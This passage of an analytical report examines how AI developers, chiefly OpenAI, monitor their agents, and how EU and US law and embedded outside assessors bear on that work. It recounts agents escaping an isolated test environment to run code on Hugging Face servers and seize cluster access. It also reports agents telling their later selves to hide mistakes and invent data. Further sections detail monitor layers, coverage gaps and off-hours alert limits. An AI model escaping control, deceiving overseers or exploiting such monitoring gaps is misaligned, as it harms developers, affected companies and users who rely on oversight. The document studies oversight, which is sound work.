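The severity ratings are debatable as well. One missed case involved a command that would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no harm. A company that wants to know what its agents are willing to attempt should rate that case as more severe than would a company that only counts the damage.

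The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, credits OpenAI with withdrawing a popular system even though this somewhat hindered its own work. But he objects to its broader approach of fixing each problem as it appears, which he compares to sitting on a time bomb. OpenAI would reply that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so some problems will appear only in use. Limited use under close monitoring is a good way to find problems that monitors can detect, but a developer that trains away each problem it finds may be left mainly with the ones its monitors miss.

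### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model's cybersecurity skills when its agents escaped from the environment meant to isolate them. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

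The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors in those evaluations. Four months earlier, OpenAI had said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Even if that figure was accurate, monitoring coding traffic gave no protection here, because cybersecurity evaluations were a different kind of traffic. Coverage figures are useful only if they include every place where an agent has tools and could cause harm.

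OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company used the pause to strengthen its training environments and monitor more of them.

### Four layers of review

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the expanded system. Cheap checks cover a large amount of traffic, and more expensive ones examine what the cheap checks flag. There are four layers:

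- Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI has set them to catch as many cases as possible, at the cost of more false alarms.
- Layer 1 is a judge model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the other agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version searches for security incidents that need a response, and another for behaviour that researchers should study.
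- Layer 3 covers sensitive workloads. It compares the transcript with network logs and other technical records before it decides whether to alert a person.

Layer 3 matters because it does not depend on what the agent wrote. The network log can record an outside connection even if the agent leaves it out of its reasoning. Such omissions are more likely with GPT-6 Astra because its reasoning is shorter.

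According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, traffic goes straight to Layer 1 if it comes from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's most advanced models or from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. In both cases, Layer 1 checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever it summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Without that limit, an agent that worked for several hours in one turn could go unchecked for much of that time.

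The summaries need checking because they are the agent's instructions to its later self. In September, OpenAI disclosed that some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had used their summaries to tell the next stage to hide mistakes. One agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI detected this kind of instruction in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from Sol's training and in 0.27% of those from Astra's. Some of that difference could come from missed cases, as with Astra's lower number of flags for misconduct.

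The monitors run alongside the agents and do not delay their actions. OpenAI also does not lower a model's reward when its work triggers an alert, because that could teach the model to hide its reasoning. Preventing harm therefore depends on other protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists isolated environments, safeguards that block actions, and the model's own alignment.

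### Estimating what the probes miss

OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. It has not published the results, but an invented example shows how to use such a sample.

Suppose the probes examine a million trajectories in a week and flag 100,000. The later layers confirm 420 real faults among those. They also review 45,000 of the 900,000 unflagged trajectories and confirm nine faults there.

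| | Flagged by the probes | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Reviewed by Layer 1 | 100,000 | 45,000 |
| Faults confirmed | 420 | 9 |
| Estimated faults in all | 420 | 180 |

The sample covers a twentieth of the unflagged traffic, so nine faults in the sample suggest that the probes missed about 9 × 20 = 180. Adding the 420 they caught would bring the total to 600 and make their detection rate 420/600, or 70%. Because nine is a small count, the number of missed faults could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 340, which puts the detection rate between 55% and 84%.

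Even if the 45,000 trajectories contained no faults, the rest of the unflagged traffic could still contain as many as 60. This limit is based on a statistical rule: when a sample contains no cases, the average number in samples of that size could still be as high as about three, at 95% confidence.

The calculation assumes that the later layers recognise every fault they review. If they recognised only 60%, whether or not the probes had flagged them, the whole system would confirm only 429 of 1,000 faults. The probes' detection rate would still be 70%, with 700 faults in the flagged traffic and 300 in the rest.

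A worse possibility is that the probes and the later layers both have trouble detecting the same faults. If Layer 1 and the layers after it detected 80% of the faults in flagged traffic but only 30% of those in unflagged traffic, there would be 525 flagged faults and 600 unflagged ones. The probes' true detection rate would then be 47%, but the estimate from the sample would still be 70%. People could find this error only by reading some of the unflagged trajectories themselves or planting known faults in them.

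Random sampling is also a poor way to catch a single serious fault, because a fault that the probes miss has a 5% chance of reaching Layer 1. The probes would have to miss the same kind of fault 14 times for an even chance that the sample included at least one case, and 45 times for a 90% chance.

### Coverage and working hours

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can run tools. It also monitors most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal Codex traffic. This closes the gap the Hugging Face incident exposed, at least for the strongest models. An unknown share of the other models' workloads remains unmonitored.

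The highest-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Diario TI reports that whether anyone responds at night depends on the traffic.

| Internal traffic | First layer | When alerts can call staff |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the most advanced models | Layer 1 | At any hour |
| Codex use by employees | Layer 1 | Never; these alerts are off |
| Other monitored traffic | Layer 0 | In working hours |

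OpenAI attributes these limits to false alarms. Even if only one in 100,000 reviews ended in a false alert, a million reviews a day would produce ten, and staff who keep being woken by false alerts will soon stop taking the system seriously. But restricting alerts to working hours removes much of the benefit of fast detection. If an agent triggered an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it could have 63 hours before anyone checked the alert at 9 a.m. on Monday.

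OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would make monitoring less dependent on staff at night, but unanswered false alarms would stop legitimate work. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room on its *Safety* news page, describing it as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

### How much the published results prove

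OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes responders would have had "time to interrupt the activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

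The replay is good evidence that the monitors can recognise that incident, but weaker evidence that they would catch the next one, because OpenAI built the expanded system after the incident and knew what it had to catch. The replay also does not show how much the new layers added, because OpenAI's earlier monitors were inactive in those evaluations and might also have raised an alert if switched on. It would be useful to replay the same records with the earlier monitors and report how many false alerts each version produced on ordinary evaluations.

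The 30-hour lead would also have helped only if somebody had responded to the alert in time. The agents were taking an evaluation, not training. If evaluations count as other traffic, an alert on a Friday evening could have gone unanswered for more than 30 hours.

A real case from September is more convincing. During training, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that the team could investigate while the run continued. OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning for its most advanced models and resumed it 11 days later, on 1 October.

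The model had already reached the internet when the alert came. An agent making one tool call every ten seconds would make 108 calls in those 18 minutes. That delay is short enough to limit an attack that takes hours, but far too long to stop an agent from deleting a database or sending out a confidential file.

Earlier cases took much longer to detect. Of the incidents it disclosed in September, OpenAI discovered one from 15 May after ten days and one from 18 July after 22 days. Detection has probably become faster since then, but a list of detected cases cannot prove it, because a case that the monitors miss completely has no detection time and does not count in the average.

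OpenAI now has a formal process for publishing such incidents, which it admits it used to disclose irregularly. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that any employee can propose a case and technical staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI warns that these cases do not show how often misalignment occurs. They are most useful to other developers, who can check whether their own monitors would have caught the same behaviour.

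OpenAI has not published its monitors' detection rates, which are the most important missing figures. It tests the monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, so it must have counts of what they caught. It reports only that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because it had written the monitor's instructions to suit Sol. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside review, examined the system as it existed up to 21 July and did not cover the later changes.

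OpenAI has some reason to keep detailed figures secret, because a future model could learn from them which kinds of misconduct usually go unnoticed. But the company could publish the detection rate for a few broad categories, with the number of test cases and false alerts per day, without revealing much that would help a model evade the monitors. Readers could then judge whether a month without serious alerts was reassuring.

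### The version for customers

OpenAI runs a version of this system when customers use tools with models that cross the critical cybersecurity threshold in its safety rules, including GPT-6 Astra. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have it send alerts to their own software. Unlike the internal system, it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff, so the customer has to investigate.

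This monitoring covers requests with tools made through OpenAI's Responses API, but not those made through its Chat Completions API, which serves the same purpose. If the shop's agent used Chat Completions, the shop would have none of this protection and might not realise it.

With the Responses API, the monitor could compare the agent's note that a refund needed approval with its later claim that a manager had approved it. It could not check the shop's records to see whether the manager had. In its monitoring, OpenAI also respects its agreements with some customers to keep none of their data, which can limit how much context the monitor has. The monitor might then receive the claim without the note that contradicts it if the two were far apart in the conversation.

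## What official guidance and law require

OpenAI largely decides what to monitor and what to publish about the results. Governments have begun to limit that choice by requiring companies to keep logs, monitor systems in use and report serious incidents. These requirements mostly concern records and harm, and companies can still decide whether and how to measure coherence. A US federal report from March 2026, which imposes no requirements, helps explain why precise rules would be hard to write.

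### What practitioners told NIST

For that report, Rao and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected the problems that people meet when they monitor AI in use. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a larger one with NIST's AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into six kinds of monitoring, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way:

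- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operational: does its infrastructure provide a consistent service?
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- Security: can it withstand attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and policies?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Coherence has no category of its own, so the faults of the online shop's agent would fall into several. The two kettle answers and the impossible refund probabilities belong under functionality. The false approval belongs partly under human factors, because it hid from the customer what the agent had done, and partly under security, where Rao and colleagues place deceptive behaviour. The curt tone belongs under human factors, and the forbidden sales pitch could count as functionality or compliance. If the shop gave each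 category to a different team, it might leave nobody responsible for comparing the agent's notes with its payments.

Participants asked how to tell when drift has made a model stale. They lacked agreed baselines and thresholds for deciding when a change should trigger a review. Correct answers for live traffic often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. The shop's nightly test avoids both problems for its 200 fixed questions, but not for the questions customers ask.

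One participant said that quick fixes interfere with measuring drift. If the shop rewrites its agent's instructions after every alarm, the scores from before and after are no longer for the same system. A long record of scores is then useful only if the shop also records each change.

Rao and colleagues treat variable outputs as a barrier to every kind of monitoring. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. The shop's estimate of how often its coherence evaluator detects faults rested on only five missed faults, so it would mislead without its margin of error.

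Another problem they report is that monitors have little direct access to a model's reasoning, components and data. They say chain-of-thought monitoring shows early promise but needs more research. In one exercise they describe, several teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Deployers of closed models also lack this data, and wider access can be hard to arrange because activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not legally share.

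Participants also asked how to monitor sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A sycophantic agent is hard to keep coherent because it gives different answers to customers who hope for different things.

The basic questions about monitoring remain open:

- Who should monitor a system, and who should fix what the monitor finds?
- How often should checks run, and what should trigger a new evaluation? One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"
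- How should a company divide the work between software and people?
- How does monitoring differ from an audit?

Rao and colleagues do not answer these questions. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the document, describes the document's main contribution as recording challenges and experts' views, and invites comments. The document imposes no requirements on companies. A separate memorandum from the White House budget office sets continuous-monitoring requirements for federal agencies.

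The evidence has limits even as a survey of opinion. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The report lists more than 250 participants, but its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. The literature search ended in June 2025, before OpenAI published its monitorability evaluations or described its monitoring of internal agents, so some of the gaps may be smaller now, at least at the largest developers.

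### The EU's duties and their dates

The EU AI Act creates binding duties, but its main monitoring rules cover only "high-risk" systems, meaning those for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those in products that already fall under EU safety law. The shop's returns agent would almost certainly be outside both groups. If the shop also bought a tool to rank job applicants, that tool would probably be high-risk.

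The Act places many duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The provider of the hiring tool might therefore be a small software company that built it on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. That company would have a legal duty to monitor the tool but no more access to the model's raw reasoning than any other customer.

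The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in both the technical standards and the national bodies that would apply the rules.

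| Duty | Who must act | What they must do | Formal start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep its logs and report risks | Same as Article 12 |
| Article 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | 2 August 2026 |
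| Article 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

The last two dates are misleading. The Omnibus amendments that the European Union adopted set no new date for the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so the Act's general start date applies, which EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists as 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus postponed both the section that determines which systems are high-risk and the requirements that Article 72 monitoring is supposed to check. Articles 72 and 73 will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027, though the Omnibus does not state this explicitly.

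Many existing systems may remain exempt for longer, because the Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the postponed rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 could remain exempt indefinitely if its provider never significantly changed its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

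This could give drift detection a legal use. If the hiring tool's provider switched to a new underlying model in 2028, a regulator might treat that as a significant change in design. A deployer who detected the switch would have reason to ask whether the tool had come under the Act.

### What the logs have to show

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to log events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

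There is no comparable list for a hiring tool, and Article 12 does not mention chains of thought, token probabilities or repeated answers. Suppose the tool scores the same application 82 on Monday and 61 on Thursday. The shop can find the contradiction by searching for duplicate applications if the log contains the inputs and scores, but not if it contains only the time of each request. The provider has to choose a level of detail appropriate to the tool's purpose, and two providers could reasonably choose differently.

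A record of which model version produced each score would also help show whether the system had been modified, and it would let the shop distinguish a change in the model from a change in the applicants.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use". The provider therefore writes much of the deployer's monitoring plan. If the instructions required the shop to resubmit 50 old applications every month and compare the scores, the shop would have to do it. If they covered only outages and error messages, the shop could follow them carefully and not notice unstable scores.

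Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with suitable training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. Stopping matters more to the affected applicants than reporting, but it depends on somebody noticing the fault.

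The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months would be too short to detect drift in some systems. A shop that recruits every October for the Christmas season could delete its logs in April and have nothing to compare with the next October's scores. The duty also covers only logs under the deployer's control, so it gives the shop no right to a closed model's raw reasoning.

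Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but two deployers of the same model may have to monitor it under different rules.

### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 imposes the broadest of the four duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could matter if one agent screened applications and another arranged interviews.

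Of those requirements, Article 15 comes closest to addressing coherence. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it consistently throughout their life. But a steady average could arguably satisfy this even if individual results were unstable. Suppose the hiring tool assesses 90% of applicants correctly every month, but often gives different results when run again on the same application. Its accuracy would be consistent, but an applicant's result would depend partly on chance. Article 72 does not require the repeated runs that would reveal this.

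The Commission could still ask for such tests in its template for monitoring plans. The original Act required it to adopt a template and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. Both would have been part of an implementing act, which is binding. In July, after the deadline had passed, the Omnibus replaced that obligation with a requirement to issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027.

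Guidance gives providers more freedom than a binding list would, which suits a field without settled methods. It also makes it easier to leave out a test that might produce awkward results. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows the rules for listed uses starting on 2 December 2027, so providers may have only three months to adapt their plans to the template.

### When an incident has to be reported

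Incoherence alone is not a reportable incident under the Act. A recital reproduced on Springlex, an unofficial copy of the law, defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Unstable scores from the hiring tool might qualify if they led to unlawful discrimination against applicants, but an invented approval for a kettle refund would not.

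artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out the time limits. The provider must report immediately after it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. In any case, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs more time to investigate can send an incomplete report first.

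These limits start when a company becomes aware of an incident, not when the incident happens. OpenAI took 22 days to discover one of the incidents it disclosed in September. The Act's high-risk rules did not govern that case, but a 15-day limit would have allowed a report as late as 37 days after the event. A company with poor monitoring gets more time to report, and it never has to report an incident it doesn't discover. The limits therefore need to be backed by a serious duty to monitor.

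The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule is useful for intermittent faults like those at Anthropic in 2025. Rewriting the system prompt immediately might stop the harm but destroy the best evidence of its cause. To avoid this, the provider can notify the authorities quickly and then make the repair.

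The Commission has also been late with guidance on incident reports. The Act required it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and asked for comments.

### General-purpose models and their written reasoning

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest rules apply to models classed as a systemic risk because of their capabilities and reach. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission. The Commission has published a reporting template and states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

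The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties are mandatory. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to monitor models after release, for example through user feedback and channels for reporting problems.

It also commits them to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its chains of thought if available. Evaluators should get similar access to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Models that are at least as safe as one already assessed are exempt.

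This is an improvement on the summaries that ordinary customers get. But the Code does not set a minimum monitorability score or specify how an evaluator should test for contradictions. People could also disagree about what counts as adequate access. Access to the text is less useful when a model writes little of it, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes does.

The duties for general-purpose models started to apply in August 2025, and the power to fine their providers followed a year later. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

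The Omnibus gives the AI Office further powers over certain AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can demand information and carry out inspections. If a company refuses, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover, which would be up to €5 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion. It can also fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers. These powers give the Office a practical way to obtain logs and reasoning, but it still has to know what to ask for.

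### State laws in California and New York

American states have concentrated on the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

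Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This resembles the mismatch between the shop agent's notes and its claim about the manager, but the scale is very different, because the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

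SB 53 does not specify how a developer should detect such deception. A developer could read the chain of thought, use activation probes, compare network logs with the model's account, or do none of these and discover the deception only after an accident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they do not have to hire any.

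New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the usual 15 days under California's SB 53. Both deadlines depend on the developer recognising the incident, and neither law prescribes a measure of consistent reasoning.

The shop has no reporting duty under either law because it only uses a model. This leaves a gap when an agent's trajectory is split between two companies. The shop's payment records might reveal a dangerous pattern that the developer cannot see. The developer would have to report that pattern, but could do so only if the shop passed on the evidence.

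Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt more directly with checking developers. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. A register would help a deployer find an auditor, but someone would still have to decide what an audit of coherence should test. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

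## Outside assessors inside the laboratories

Reporting duties still depend on what the developer's own monitors detect, and the online shop can't check whether OpenAI's monitor would detect its agent inventing an approval. An outside assessor could check, but only with access that customers don't have.

How far the shop can trust an assessor's report depends on who pays for the work, who chooses what to examine, how much raw data the assessor gets, who decides what to publish, and whether the assessor stays on or only visits. In 2026, developers gave outside assessors access on very different terms.

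### METR's pilot with four developers

The broadest exercise was a pilot by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit with fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought that customers cannot get. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its work was advancing.

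METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity; monitoring is relevant mainly to opportunity. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

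This is weak evidence of how well any one company's monitor works. METR judged the four companies together and tried not to invite comparisons between them. The companies also supplied most of the information about their monitoring, so METR was often assessing a company's description of its monitor.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, separately from the risk report. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, call it the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's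 internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices.

METR had better terms for the pilot than it had accepted before. Some earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for a company's approval, but the four companies in the pilot had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their feedback.

The companies could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removed information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says nothing else important to those conclusions is missing. Readers have to trust its judgement on this. METR acknowledges pressures on that judgement. It says it depends on good relations with the companies, was slow to object to removals, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that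 were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. Suppose five companies had taken part, four with monitors that caught 90% of planted faults and one with a monitor that caught 50%. If the fifth had left, readers would have seen an average of 90% instead of 82%. No public evidence shows that any company left, but a silent exit would not have left any.

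### Six days at OpenAI

In July and August, two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents behind the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI first allowed them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. CNBC (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for this work. The team published its findings in August. In a separate outside review, Rein and Kaufman tested OpenAI's monitors and found gaps in their coverage.

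The access had serious limits. According to Charnock and colleagues, the team could not query the model involved or directly access relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. Time was also short. At five minutes per transcript, three people working eight hours a day for six days could read about 1,700 transcripts, while OpenAI's monitors had reviewed tens of millions by March.

The team therefore left much of the reading to AI agents, although it considered them far less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, as saying that the agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An assessor who relies on judge models has the same problem as the developer, but much less time to measure how often the judges are wrong.

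### The promises of September

Most outside testing had given evaluators even less. They usually received a nearly finished model shortly before release and tested it through the same kind of connection customers use. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

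Apollo Research studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that, even with more time, tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures. Assessors cannot find out by questioning a model, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every place where it uses the model.

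In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord. They agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

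The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", and a company could arguably satisfy the auditor clause with anything from a week of tests to a permanent inspector. CNBC notes that it was still undecided how evaluators would be funded, how much access they would have and whom they would report to. Existing proposals could have made the clause more precise. At its launch in January, for example, the research institute AVERI proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, which MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes.

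### Accenture at Anthropic

In mid-September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work. Its staff are to test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they should be able to observe training, speak with employees, and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. This is the widest access that any developer has promised.

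It also has the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. That alone would be manageable, since companies in other industries also pay their financial auditors. But Accenture and Anthropic also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, that promotes Anthropic's products to large companies. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude's monitoring, it would be reporting a defect in a product that its parent company helps sell.

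A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard. NPR found no mention of the conflict in Accenture's or Anthropic's press release, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. It says it is paying because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". With a pooled fund, a developer could not punish a critical assessor by cancelling its contract. Anthropic was also discussing pilots of some "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profit evaluators, in which the evaluators would use their own money.

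### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The two have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors but have not settled its scope.
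- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment during the later stages of training. This will take six weeks, and the two intend to follow it with about eight more in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting models' internal activity, will use its own software to monitor training runs and investigate unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings.

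Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detail about its terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether training gives models an incentive for subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning.

These match the four claims in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a proposal from six weeks earlier. Apollo therefore largely chose its own questions, but OpenAI has considerable control over the evidence. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports, citing TechCrunch, that Apollo's access includes relevant code and data, and the results of training runs with the available reasoning and rewards. Apollo can also query intermediate versions of the models, but its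 access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo's last question matters most for monitoring, because the evidence that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests. An outside team that can read the raw reasoning could check that evidence in other ways. But Apollo is looking only for reasoning about subversion, so its results might not show whether a monitor would catch a careless lie about a refund.

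METR has a narrower subject but more freedom. It sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. For these it uses intermediate versions of the model, records of the model's training and test attempts, and the monitoring records for the run. With both sets of records, METR could estimate the detection rate, which OpenAI has not published.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than what METR proposed in October. METR wanted to survey misalignment broadly and, ideally, have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. A detection rate from one training run might not hold for employees' coding agents, let alone for customers' sessions.

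### Talking to staff

A company's employees may know things that aren't in its documents and logs, such as which monitor often breaks or which alerts everyone ignores. OpenAI's restrictions on outside assessors' conversations with employees have drawn some of the strongest criticism.

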